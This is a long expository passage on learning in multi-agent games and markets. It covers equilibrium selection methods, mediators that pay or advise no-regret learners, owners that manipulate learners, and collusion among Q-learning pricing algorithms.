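Unlike Marden and colleagues' original rule, the extension requires agents to see one another's actions. The critic also needs a separate value for every joint action in every state, and ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions. Any condition on the original rule, such as interdependence, must hold in every state at every stage. The theorems give no estimate of how long learning takes.

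### Broadcasting one bit

If agents can communicate even a little, they don't have to wait for rare experiments. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025) proposes a method in which all agents first act at random for a set number of rounds. After each round, an agent with payoff u broadcasts 1 with probability ε^(1 − u) and 0 otherwise. Each agent counts how often it used each action in rounds when everyone broadcast 1. When exploration ends, it commits to the action with the highest count.

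Since agents draw their bits independently, the probability that everyone broadcasts 1 is ε^(n − W). High-total joint actions therefore get the most unanimous rounds. For the stag hunt, we can divide the payoffs by 5 to bring them below 1 and set ε to 0.01:

| Joint action | Probability that both broadcast 1 | Expected unanimous rounds in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hunt stag | 15.8% | 39.6 |
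| Both hunt hare | 2.5% | 6.3 |
| Each mismatch | 0.16% | 0.4 |

After 1,000 rounds, each hunter has a count of about 40 for stag and 7 for hare, so both almost certainly commit to stag. The method requires a single best joint action and a small enough ε (here, below about 0.031), but it doesn't require interdependence.

Kiremitci and colleagues prove that, with the right exploration length, the expected total shortfall from the best joint action grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They also tested Marden and colleagues' rule on a game with ten agents and two actions each. Even with the best ε they tried, the agents spent almost none of 10¹⁰ rounds at the best joint action, and the average total payoff was about 11% below the maximum. This result comes from one game, chosen by the developers of a competing method, but the rule's formula also suggests that learning would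 be slow. With ten agents, c must be above 10, so even at ε = 0.1 each content agent experiments less than once in ten billion rounds.

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) presents a later version that works in stochastic games. Each agent draws a complete strategy, with an action for every state, and follows it for a phase of many rounds apart from occasional random actions. It then estimates the value of that strategy and the value of its best response. The agent can broadcast 1 only if its strategy's value is within a chosen tolerance of the best response's value. A small tolerance restricts the search to approximate equilibria, while a very large one allows any outcome.

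The designer can also choose the target. If the probability of broadcasting 1 depends on the logarithm of an agent's payoff, the agents maximise the product of their payoffs, which penalises inequality, instead of the sum. In the three-action game above, the products are 18, 25 and 16, so the target changes from A to B.

In simulations with three agents, three states and three actions, the strategies with the most unanimous phases came close to the target on average over 50 runs. This took up to a million exploration phases of 200 or 250 rounds each. The game has 19,683 joint strategies. With six states it would have 387 million, and agents that sample strategies uniformly would rarely try the best one.

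### Prosocial rewards and optimistic evaluation

Neural network agents usually face too many possible situations to list their strategies in a table. Designers can instead change the rewards that the agents train on, or how the agents compute each learning step.

A prosocial agent gives some weight to what the others earn. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer studied such agents in stag hunts. Suppose each hunter trains on (1 − s) times its own payoff plus s times the other's. Hunting stag is then the better choice if the other hunter does so with probability above

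(3/4)(1 − s).

With s = 1/2, the threshold falls from 3/4 to 3/8. Under gradient dynamics, the stag basin grows from 12.5% to 71.9% of starting points. Agents that start at 1/2 reach stag instead of hare.

Stag hunting is also an equilibrium under the original payoffs, so the designer can remove the prosocial term and the hunters will keep hunting stag. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, equal weights make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, but the agents would learn to defect again once they trained on their own payoffs. Prosocial rewards also don't select between the two equilibria of a battle of the sexes when both have the same total payoff.

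Pareto actor-critic, a method by Filippos Christianos, Georgios Papoudakis and Stefano Albrecht, keeps the rewards unchanged but has each agent judge an action as if the others would respond in the way that is best for that agent. In the stag hunt, stag is then worth 4 and hare 3, whatever the partner is currently doing, so both hunters move towards stag. An ordinary actor-critic agent judges an action by how well it does against the others' current behaviour, so a hunter whose partner mostly hunts hare learns to avoid stag.

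This optimism is justified in the games the method is meant for, where everyone agrees on the best outcome. In a battle of the sexes, each player would choose its own favourite outcome, expecting the other to go along, and they would fail to coordinate.

### Taking the other agents' learning into account

Ordinary policy-gradient agents treat other agents' strategies as fixed during each update. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in which an agent also accounts for how its strategy will affect the other agent's next update.

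In the stag hunt, let the hunters choose stag with probabilities x and y. Hunter 1's ordinary slope is 4y − 3. If hunter 1 expects hunter 2 to take a gradient step of size δ, it adds a correction with two factors. Raising x by a small amount makes hunter 2's step in y larger by 4δ times that amount, and each unit of y is worth 4x to hunter 1. The corrected slope is

4y − 3 + 16δx.

If both hunters are at 0.7, the ordinary slope is −0.2, so they drift towards hare. With δ = 0.1, the correction adds 1.12 to the slope, so they move towards stag. If both hunters use the correction, the boundary between the basins moves from x + y = 1.5 to x + y = 1.07, and the stag basin grows from 12.5% to 43.1% of starting points.

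Later methods, including SOS, COLA and POLA, refined LOLA. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested another method from this family, Meta-MAPG, which accounts for several future updates. The own-learning part of its correction captures how an agent's current strategy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning part captures how that strategy affects the other agents' updates.

In a stag hunt run from a 21 by 21 grid of starting probabilities, the share of starting points that led to stag grew from 27.0% under ordinary policy gradient to 42.6% under Meta-MAPG. The additional points lay along the edge of the region that led to stag under policy gradient, and every point in that region still led to stag. Ordinary policy gradient with a larger step size reached only 27.2%, so larger updates don't explain the gain.

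A separate test of 100 runs per method compared the parts of the correction:

| Method | Reached stag | Cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning part only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning part only | 42% | 32% |
| Both parts | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning part accounts for nearly all of the effect. The evidence is stronger in the prisoner's dilemma, where the 95% confidence intervals for policy gradient (4% to 15%) and the peer-learning part (24% to 42%) do not overlap. In the stag hunt, the two intervals overlap slightly.

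The correction doesn't generally disappear at an equilibrium, so agents that keep using it can settle away from one. This doesn't happen in the stag hunt, where the equilibria are at the corners of the square. It does happen with the two firms that sell at a price of 10 − q₁ − q₂. Without the correction, each produces 10/3 and earns 11.1. If each firm expects the other to respond to its output, the slope of its profit becomes 10 − 2q₁ − q₂ + δq₁. With δ = 0.5, both end up producing 4 and earning only 8, because each expands to make the other cut back.

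Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore switch the correction off, or fade it out, after a warm-up period. If the agents are close enough to the target equilibrium by then, ordinary policy gradient brings them to it. In 80 stag hunt runs per method, the success rate was 42.5% with the correction switched off after the warm-up, 41.25% with it left on and 31.25% without it. Switching it off rather than leaving it on made no clear difference in this game.

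The results with neural networks are much less convincing. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked where two agents must cooperate, the average final score was 4.77 with the peer-learning part, 3.10 with ordinary training and 2.71 with the full correction. Each average covers 25 runs, and the median run scored zero under every method. One run that scored 117 contributed 4.68 of the 4.77 points. None of the 25 runs that switched the correction off at a fixed time succeeded. In three other coordination tasks, the results mostly showed no clear difference between the methods, and in a neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma the agents learned to defect. So far there is no good evidence that the effect seen in small games also occurs in large ones.

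### Comparing the methods

| Method | What an agent needs | Time and scale | Effect of one agent that departs from the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial and error with moods | Its own payoffs, without noise | Long-run guarantee; very slow with many agents | If it acts at random, the others can't stay content |
| Belief testing | Its own payoff table and the others' actions | Long-run guarantee; very long epochs | By exploring more, it can tilt the outcome its way |
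| Zhang and colleagues' actor-critic | The others' actions and a value for every joint action | Long-run guarantee; small games only | Depends on the rule inside |
| One-bit feedback | Its own payoffs and one bit from each agent | Finite-time guarantee; small games only | By always broadcasting 0, it prevents any count from rising |
| Prosocial rewards | The others' rewards | Works with ordinary neural training; no general guarantee | It can exploit cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma |
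| Pareto actor-critic | The others' actions during training | Works with neural training; needs a shared best outcome | The others may go on hunting stag alone |
| Opponent-aware learning | A model of how the others learn | Extra computation per step; good evidence only from small games | The correction is wrong if the agent doesn't learn as expected |

A designer who controls all the agents can rule out deliberate departures, but a faulty or outdated agent can have the same effect. Suppose one hunter always hunts hare and the other uses the LOLA correction with δ = 0.2. The second hunter's slope is then −3 + 3.2x, where x is its probability of hunting stag. If x starts above 0.94, it rises to 1 and stays there, and the hunter earns 0 in every round because the correction assumes a response that the other hunter never makes. A smaller correction avoids this but also does less to enlarge the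 stag basin.

One-bit feedback is more sensitive to small differences in agents' settings. Kiremitci and colleagues show that an agent with a smaller ξ (their name for ε in the broadcasting rule) gives its own payoff more weight in the group's target. So the designer should set ξ centrally and check it again whenever someone replaces an agent.

For a few agents with a few actions each, one-bit feedback is the most practical of the methods with guarantees, because it has a finite-time bound and works in the stag hunt without changing the payoffs. For neural agents, prosocial rewards are a sensible first choice when the target is an equilibrium of the original game. The designer can then restore the original rewards, continue training and check whether the agents keep playing the same equilibrium.

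## Influencing agents whose learning rule you do not choose

Belief testing, one-bit feedback and similar rules work only if someone installs them in every agent. In most markets each agent has its own owner, who picks its software and can replace it at any time. A platform, regulator or central bank that can't choose the agents' learning rules can still change what the agents experience while they learn.

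A designer can use payments to change what an action earns, or information to change what an agent can learn from. For example, a platform that publishes what every action would have earned lets own-action learners become counterfactual learners. The designer can also give advice, which agents are free to ignore, or change the rules of the game. In a stag hunt, if one hunter chooses first and the other sees the choice, the second hunter's best reply to stag is stag, so the first does best by hunting stag. Auction formats and restrictions on pricing algorithms also change the rules.

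### Paying learners to switch

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study a mediator that knows the game, watches T rounds of play and can add non-negative payments to the players' payoffs. It doesn't know the players' update rules, only that each player's total regret (counting the payments) stays below some bound R(T) that grows more slowly than T. The mediator succeeds if play approaches a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round shrinks to zero.

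In the stag hunt, suppose the mediator promises to pay 4 to any hunter who hunts stag alone. Stag is then worth 4 and hare is worth 3, whatever the other hunter does. Any promise above 3 is enough to make stag always the better choice. Once both hunters hunt stag, neither is alone, so the mediator pays nothing.

The cost of the transition can be calculated for a particular learning rule. Suppose both hunters use multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 and start with a 1% probability of hunting stag. While the promise stands, stag earns exactly 1 more than hare in every round, so the odds on stag grow by a factor of e^0.1 each time. The hunters pass the 3/4 threshold after 57 rounds. The mediator pays an expected total of about 79, and the pair then earns 2 more per round than it did hunting hare. After 100 rounds, each hunter chooses stag with probability 0.996, so neither has a reason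 to go back to hare if the mediator withdraws the promise.

For an arbitrary pure equilibrium, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the scheme has two parts. A player who takes the target action gets a small bonus α, plus 1 if anyone else failed to take theirs. The extra 1 covers the most that the others' deviation could have cost, so the target action is always better by at least α. Each round in which a player does something else therefore adds at least α to its regret, and there can be at most R(T)/α such rounds. With n players, the average payment to each is at most about

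α + nR(T)/(αT).

A smaller α saves on bonuses but makes the players slower to comply. Setting α near √(nR(T)/T) balances the two terms, and if regret grows like √T, the average payment shrinks only like T^(−1/4). For two players with R(T) = √T, the guaranteed upper bound on the average payment is 0.28 after 10,000 rounds and 0.028 after 100 million. The stag hunt is cheaper because stag is a strict equilibrium, so the hunters need no bonus once they are both playing it.

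### When the budget is too small

If the mediator can promise a lone stag hunter only s < 3, both hunting hare remains an equilibrium. The promise still helps because it lowers the threshold for stag from 3/4 to (3 − s)/(4 − s). With s = 2, the threshold is 1/2, so hunters who start at 0.6 would reach stag, but those who start at 0.4 would not.

Any fixed total budget can also fail. Suppose the mediator has 400 to spend, enough for 100 payments of 4. Two learners could hunt stag together for 10,000 rounds, then play 100 rounds with one hunting stag and the other hare, which empties the fund, and then hunt hare forever. The mismatches give the hare hunter a regret of at most 100, which is within a √T bound after 10,000 rounds. Once the money has run out, hare is the best reply to hare, so neither hunter accumulates more regret. Zhang, Farina and colleagues use a similar construction to prove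 that no fixed budget works against every no-regret learner.

The same problem affects a promise that expires. It works on learners that use multiplicative weights, but learners that hunt stag only until the promise expires and then return to hare also have no regret. A guarantee for all no-regret learners needs a permanent promise and a total budget that can keep growing, though more slowly than T. I don't expect ordinary learning software to behave like the pair that emptied the fund, but two cooperating owners might, because if the promise exceeds 5, they collect more when one hunts stag and the other hare than the 8 they would earn by hunting stag together.

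### When the mediator sees only the moves that happen

Steering is harder in games with several stages, where the mediator may never find out what a player would have done in a situation that didn't arise. The same 2023 paper illustrates this with a stag hunt for n hunters. There are n + 1 equally likely situations. In n of them, a different hunter is alone each time and gets 1/2 for hare and 0 for stag. In the remaining one, all n hunters choose in turn, starting with a random hunter. Everyone gets 1 if all choose stag, but as soon as one chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets 0. The hunters can't tell which situation they are in.

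Suppose everyone chooses hare. The mediator could pay hunters who choose stag when alone, but hunters will still be alone at times after everyone has switched to stag, so the payments would never stop. The only other time the mediator can pay is when a hunter goes first in the group, chooses stag, and sees the next one choose hare. Being first in the group is n times rarer than being alone, so the payment has to exceed n/2 to make up for the hares the hunter gives up. With 100 hunters, that is more than 50, while the game's highest payoff is 1.

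No fixed limit on single payments therefore works in every game of this kind. Steering is possible again if the limit can grow with the number of rounds, T, but the guaranteed bound on the average payment shrinks only like T^(−1/8), so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds. Steering seems to work better in practice, since a limit of 8 or less was enough in most of the benchmark games the paper tested to bring players using a standard poker-solving algorithm exactly to the target.

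Payments alone also can't steer players to every mixed equilibrium, but payments combined with advice can. In a battle of the sexes where matching pays (2, 1) or (1, 2) and mismatching pays nothing, the mediator can toss a coin and recommend the same action to both players. Following the recommendation is a best reply if the other player follows it, and each player earns 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. The payments are then designed to steer players toward following the advice.

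### Steering without knowing what the agents want

A mediator seldom knows the players' payoffs, and it cannot reliably measure the difference between two actions by raising the payment for one until the agent switches to it. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that past payments can distort the result. Suppose a hunter's partner always hunts hare, which makes hare worth 3 more per round to the hunter than stag. If the mediator pays the hunter 4 per round to choose stag, then after 100 rounds stag's total payoff is 100 ahead of hare's. Once the payments stop, hare catches up by only 3 per round, so a hunter who chooses the action with the higher total keeps choosing stag for about 33 rounds. The mediator would wrongly conclude that the hunter prefers stag without payment.

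Their method instead treats the mediator and agent as opponents in a zero-sum game. After each round, the mediator lowers the payment on the actions the agent has been using and raises it on the others, keeping the sum constant. Over time, the average payments offset the differences between the actions' payoffs. For this hunter, the average payment for stag would settle at 3 more than the average payment for hare. With several agents, the mediator pays all but one to keep playing the same action while it studies the remaining agent, and sends signals to separate these episodes.

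The mediator can then choose a target that maximises its own benefit minus the payments, even if that target is not an equilibrium of the original game. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 instead of 2, so the mediator must pay each player at least 1 in every round to sustain cooperation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that their mediator approaches the best value obtainable against arbitrary no-regret agents, with a shortfall that shrinks like T^(−1/4).

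*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several stages in which the mediator sees only the outcome. Its algorithm simultaneously learns payoffs, computes a target and steers players towards it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the distance from the target shrinks like T^(−1/4) and the average payment like T^(−1/8). The paper tests the algorithm on a stag hunt where each player gets 1 if both hunt stag, 0.6 if both hunt hare, and 0.7 for hunting hare alone. Over 20 runs, the players learned to follow the mediator's advice after the first few updates, and the compensation payments then stopped. The advice improved much more slowly. It was close to random at first, so players from all ten plotted starting points first moved towards hunting stag half the time, and only later towards stag.

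Learning the payoffs takes many rounds when there are many agents. In single-stage games, Yorulmaz and Başar's bound grows as Mn³/ε², where M is the number of joint actions, n the number of agents and ε the accuracy. For ten agents with two actions each and an accuracy of 0.1, the bound is about 100 million rounds, ignoring the constant factor. Both papers also assume that an agent has no regret within each signal or context separately. An agent that ignores the signals or contexts and learns from its whole history would violate this assumption, and Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing it as an open problem.

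Related work removes other assumptions about what the mediator knows. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) covers very large populations where the mediator doesn't know how actions change the agents' situation, so it has to pay them to explore those effects. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026), a regulator infers each person's preferences from past choices to set a personal incentive for the sustainable option. A person may imitate someone harder to persuade to get a larger incentive, and an owner could program an agent to do the same to a mediator.

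### Interest-rate rules that people can learn

A central bank can choose how its interest rate responds to inflation, but not how households and firms form their expectations. Macroeconomists judge such a policy partly by whether people who learn from data would reach the intended equilibrium, in which their forecasts contain no systematic errors.

Suppose people expect inflation to be e points above the bank's target, and the bank responds by raising its interest rate by φe. The real interest rate, which is the bank's rate minus expected inflation, changes by (φ − 1)e. If each extra point on the real rate lowers inflation by c points, actual inflation exceeds the target by e − c(φ − 1)e. People then move their expectation a fraction η of the way towards what they observe, so the gap becomes

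[1 − ηc(φ − 1)]e.

Zero is a fixed point for every φ, but with small steps it is stable only if φ is above 1. If the bank holds its rate constant (φ = 0), a rise in expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, so people spend more and inflation comes out even higher than they expected. With c = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the gap grows by 5% per period and doubles in about 14 periods. With φ = 1.5, it shrinks by 2.5% per period.

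The same reasoning applies to the much more complex models that economists use. Howitt (1992), in *Interest Rate Control and Nonconvergence to Rational Expectations*, showed that under a fixed interest rate, no learning mechanism that meets a weak condition can converge to the equilibrium. Mitra and Bullard (2002), in *Learning about monetary policy rules*, used stability under learning as a test for policy rules in general. In their standard model, a rule that responds to current conditions passes if it satisfies the Taylor principle, which requires the central bank to raise its rate by more than one point for each lasting one-point rise in inflation. Preston, in *Learning about monetary policy rules when long horizon expectations matter*, finds that the same condition applies when people forecast many periods ahead.

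The result depends on how people learn. Arifovic, Bullard and Kostyshyna reported simulations in 2013 that used the same model and parameters but had people learn from one another. The intended equilibrium appeared to be stable even when the bank violated the Taylor principle. A bank that doesn't know how people learn has good reason to satisfy the principle, since violating it is safe only if they learn from one another.

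### Profiting from another player's learning rule

Players can steer each other too. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study a player, called the optimizer, who faces a no-regret learner. They prove that the optimizer can earn arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any such learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative). The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer could earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other player best-respond.

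In the stag hunt, a hunter who always hunts stag teaches the other to do the same, and both end up better off, with a payoff of 4. If the learner uses multiplicative weights as above, starting with a 1% probability of hunting stag, the committed hunter catches nothing about 46 times and comes out ahead of hunting hare only after about 186 rounds. Each owner would therefore prefer that the other owner's agent be the one to commit.

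When two firms sell at a price of 10 − q₁ − q₂, one firm can gain at the other's expense by committing to an output. If firm 1 fixes its output at 5, a learning firm 2 settles at 2.5. Firm 1 then earns 12.5 and firm 2 earns 6.25, whereas each would earn 11.1 if both learned.

Some learners lose even more than commitment would cost them. Multiplicative weights and other common rules are mean-based, which means that they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is clearly behind. Deng and colleagues use a game like this one, where each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's:

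| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer does best when it plays Bottom and the learner chooses Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always takes the action with the highest total payoff so far. During the first half, the learner chooses Left, and Middle falls 500 behind. In the second half, Left loses its small lead within about six rounds. Right then leads until the end, because Middle needs all 500 rounds to catch up. The optimizer earns about 990, or nearly 1 per round.

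The learner has almost no regret, since no single action would have done noticeably better over all 1,000 rounds. But Middle would have earned 1 in every round when it chose Right. A no-swap-regret algorithm checks for this by comparing each action with the alternatives over only the rounds in which the agent used it. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can get no more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner that has only two actions or is playing a constant-sum game.

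All this assumes that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, show that without this knowledge, and without payments, no strategy achieves the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any strategy the optimizer uses, there is a no-regret learner against which it falls short of the Stackelberg value in one of the two games, by a constant amount per round. Knowing more about the update rule can make the Stackelberg value achievable. For example, if the learner has two actions, it is enough to know that each of its steps raises its payoff. An owner who keeps both its payoffs and its algorithm private is therefore harder to exploit.

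### Owners who misinform their own agents

An owner can also get the benefits of commitment by giving its agent false information. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies owners who each report their preferences or costs to a no-regret agent, then leave the agents to play. The reports determine where the agents settle, so choosing what to report is itself a game between the owners, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game.

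In the paper's main example, two firms sell at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂, and each has a true cost of 1/2 per unit. If both report this cost truthfully, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm reports 3/8 instead, its agent produces 1/4, which is what the firm would choose if it could commit to an output first. The other agent cuts back to 1/8, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32.

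In the equilibrium of the meta-game both firms report 2/5. This table gives their profits in thousandths:

| | Firm 2 reports 1/2 | Firm 2 reports 2/5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 reports 1/2 | 27.8, 27.8 | 17.8, 31.1 |
| Firm 1 reports 2/5 | 31.1, 17.8 | 20, 20 |

Each firm does better by reporting 2/5, whatever the other reports, but when both do so, both do worse than if both were truthful. Customers gain because the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5. In this market model, truthful reports are an equilibrium only if both firms have zero costs or if at least one produces nothing when both are truthful.

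Misreporting doesn't always hurt the owners. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, both owners end up better off than with truthful reports, and in games like matching pennies their payoffs are the same. In the stag hunt, an owner could tell its agent that a hare is worth −1. The agent would then hunt stag whatever the other agent did, and the other hunter's no-regret agent would eventually join it. Each owner would then get 4, the highest payoff in the game.

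### Choosing a learning rule as a game

The choice between learning and committing can be a game too. In the market with a price of 10 − q₁ − q₂, two learning firms earn a combined profit of 22.2. Each owner would gain by replacing its learner with a program that always produces 5, as long as the other keeps learning. If both do so, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. The likely result is therefore one committed firm and one learner, with a combined profit of 18.75. A no-swap-regret rule wouldn't protect the learner, because it only prevents the committed firm from earning more than its Stackelberg value, which is the 12.5 it earns here.

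Small changes to a shared rule can cause similar trouble. Under Yang and Wu's belief-testing rule, a player in the battle of the sexes can move play to the equilibrium it prefers by exploring slightly more often than the other player. If the other player's owner makes the same change, the advantage disappears, and each owner has a reason to increase exploration further. Neither gains in the end, and the agents abandon every equilibrium more often.

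Owners who are free to choose may therefore abandon a rule even if the group does best when everyone uses it. To test a rule before relying on it, a designer can assign it to all agents but one and let the remaining agent's owner try alternatives, including a fixed action, a different learning speed and false reports to the agent. If any of these raises that owner's long-run payoff, the designer needs a way to check what owners install, or a payment large enough to cancel the gain.

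## Designing and judging markets with pricing algorithms

Many firms let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, in which over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing. When these programs learn from experience, the prices they settle on depend on what they learn from, what they remember and when they can change prices. Firms choose some of these settings, and platforms and regulators can restrict others.

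### The collusion index

Economists judge the outcome against two benchmarks. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the firms' combined profit. If the firms earn π each on average, and would earn π_N at the competitive price and π_M at the monopoly price, the collusion index is

(π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N).

It is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

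In the market that Calvano and colleagues use, two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to make. A firm that charges p against a rival charging p′ sells

e^((2 − p)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − p′)/0.25) + 1].

| Price both firms charge | Profit each | Collusion index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.87 |
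| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 |

The index measures profits, which rise quickly at first and then level off as prices move from the competitive benchmark to the monopoly one. A price halfway between the benchmarks gives an index of 0.71, so an index of 0.85 doesn't mean that prices are 85% of the way to monopoly. The index can also be positive without collusion. If the programs must choose from a short list of prices, rounding the competitive price up to the next one on the list can produce an index of 0.12. Programs that choose prices at random also score above zero in this market, because most prices on the list are above the competitive one.

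As economists use the term, collusion requires a scheme that punishes firms for cutting prices, so high prices alone don't prove it. Pricing programs may overcharge because they haven't found a more profitable price. An owner would probably replace a program that kept missing easy profits, but would have no reason to replace one that kept its price high because undercutting wouldn't be profitable.

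### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning programs in this market. Each chose among 15 prices and saw both firms' prices from the previous round, so it kept one estimate per price for each of the 225 possible price pairs. The programs chose prices at random at first and explored less over time. Across 10,000 combinations of step size and exploration schedule, the average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

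In the study's main setting, the index was 0.85. In about half the runs, each program's strategy was a best response to the other's along the path they followed. Across all runs, the programs' payoffs averaged only 0.2% below the best available.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. When both charge 1.78, a cut to about 1.6 raises a firm's profit by about 10% in that round. The other program then cut its price by about 13%, to around 1.54, and both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, this retaliation made the original cut unprofitable. The programs never learned grim trigger, under which the first exploratory price cut would have ended cooperation for a long time.

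The index fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. It was also below 0.6 when a second firm entered and left the market at random. When the programs gave future profits a weight of only 0.35, the index was 0.16, not far above what rounding can produce. Programs without memory, which can't punish anyone, also gained little. So high prices in these simulations depended mostly on the threat of punishment.

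### Own-action and counterfactual updating

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) found high prices even among programs that have no memory and give no weight to future profit. In the paper's market, two firms sell identical products that cost 2 per unit to make. Customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm, at any price up to 10, and the firms split the sale if their prices are equal. The programs choose among 100 prices about 0.10 apart. Prices of 2.03 and 2.13 are both competitive equilibria, and the monopoly price is 10.

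Both programs are Q-learners with a step size of 0.1 that always charge the price with the highest estimated value. The estimates start at random numbers between 10 and 20, above the highest possible profit of 8, which makes the programs try many prices.

An own-action program updates only its estimate for the price it charged, while a counterfactual program updates its estimates for every price. Asker and colleagues also tested a program that doesn't know the rival's price or the demand function, but does know that it would sell no more at a higher price and no less at a lower one. It corrects any estimate that contradicts this. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compare the three over 100 runs each:

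| What the program updates | Lowest final price | Median | Highest | Rounds until prices settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own action only | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10 | About 4,600 |
| Every price, exactly | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 | About 105 |
| Estimates that contradict downward-sloping demand | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 | Under 500 |

One of the own-action runs shows how prices get stuck. Both programs settled on 8.89 after 1,645 rounds, splitting the sale and earning about 3.4 each. Either could have earned 6.8 by undercutting the other at 8.79. But each program's estimate for 8.79 had dropped below 3.4 in earlier rounds, when its rival charged less, and the estimate could not recover unless the program charged 8.79 again. Programs are more likely to get stuck at high prices because half the profit at a high price can still exceed their old estimates for every other price. At a price of 3,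 each firm would earn only 0.5, and its estimate for some other price would probably be higher.

A counterfactual program compares 8.89 with 8.79 in every round, so it soon learns that undercutting is more profitable. Asker and colleagues prove that when such programs maximise current profit, they can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. If prices stayed fixed anywhere else, each program's estimates would approach the true profits against the rival's price, and at least one program would then switch to a price with a higher estimated profit. The proof also holds for other demand functions. Own-action programs, by contrast, can settle at any price on the list if their starting estimates vary enough.

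Adding competitors makes prices above the competitive level less common, though how much less depends on the market. When products were identical, own-action programs ended above the competitive price in all runs with two firms, 71.5% with three, 19.9% with four and 0.1% with ten. When products differed, as in the market of Calvano and colleagues, the programs still ended above it in 71.9% of runs with four firms and 60.6% with six.

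Random exploration lowers prices less than one might expect. Asker and colleagues let own-action programs explore for 10,000 rounds at a falling rate. The median final price was 6.27 when the exploration rate had fallen to 10% by the end, and 4.15 when it was still about 40%. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the disagreement comes from how the programs explore. High starting estimates make a program try its options mechanically, whereas their own programs explored at random and, they maintain, learned genuine collusion. This difference in exploration may also explain why their programs without memory gained so little.

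Counterfactual updating no longer guarantees competitive prices if the programs value future profits. Asker and colleagues gave programs a memory of the last round's prices and a weight of 0.95 on the future, with these median results:

| Updating | Current profit only, two firms | Future profits count, two firms | Future profits count, three firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own-action | 8.34 | 10.00 | 9.17 |
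| Counterfactual | 2.13 | 6.25 | 3.34 |
| Downward-sloping demand only | 2.13 | 7.50 | Not tested |

(The last two columns use a coarser list of prices, on which the competitive price can be as high as 2.51.)

A counterfactual program can calculate what a lower price would have earned today, but not what would have happened next. Its estimate of later earnings depends on its starting values and whatever it happened to explore. If that estimate is low, the program acts as though a price cut would start a price war, even if the rival would not respond. Two such programs can look as if they were following trigger strategies.

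Asker and colleagues also gave own-action programs a memory of past prices but no concern for the future. The median price was 8.75, close to the 8.34 without memory. Much of the overpricing by own-action programs in their market therefore has nothing to do with punishment.

### How programs without memory return to high prices

Own-action programs that keep exploring don't stay at one price forever, but they can keep returning to high prices together. The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how. Suppose cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means charging a low one. Both firms earn 2 at the high price and 1 at the low price. If they differ, the cheaper firm earns 3 and the other earns 0. Two programs with a step size of 0.1 each rate the high price at 2 and the low price at 1.9, and program 1 then explores the low price:

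| Round | Program 1 charges | Program 2 charges | Program 1's new estimates (high, low) | Program 2's new estimates (high, low) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Low | High | 2.00, 2.01 | 1.80, 1.90 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 2.00, 1.91 | 1.80, 1.81 |
| 3 | High | Low | 1.80, 1.91 | 1.80, 1.93 |
| 4 | Low | Low | 1.80, 1.82 | 1.80, 1.84 |
| 5 | Low | Low | 1.80, 1.74 | 1.80, 1.75 |
| 6 | High | High | 1.82, 1.74 | 1.82, 1.75 |

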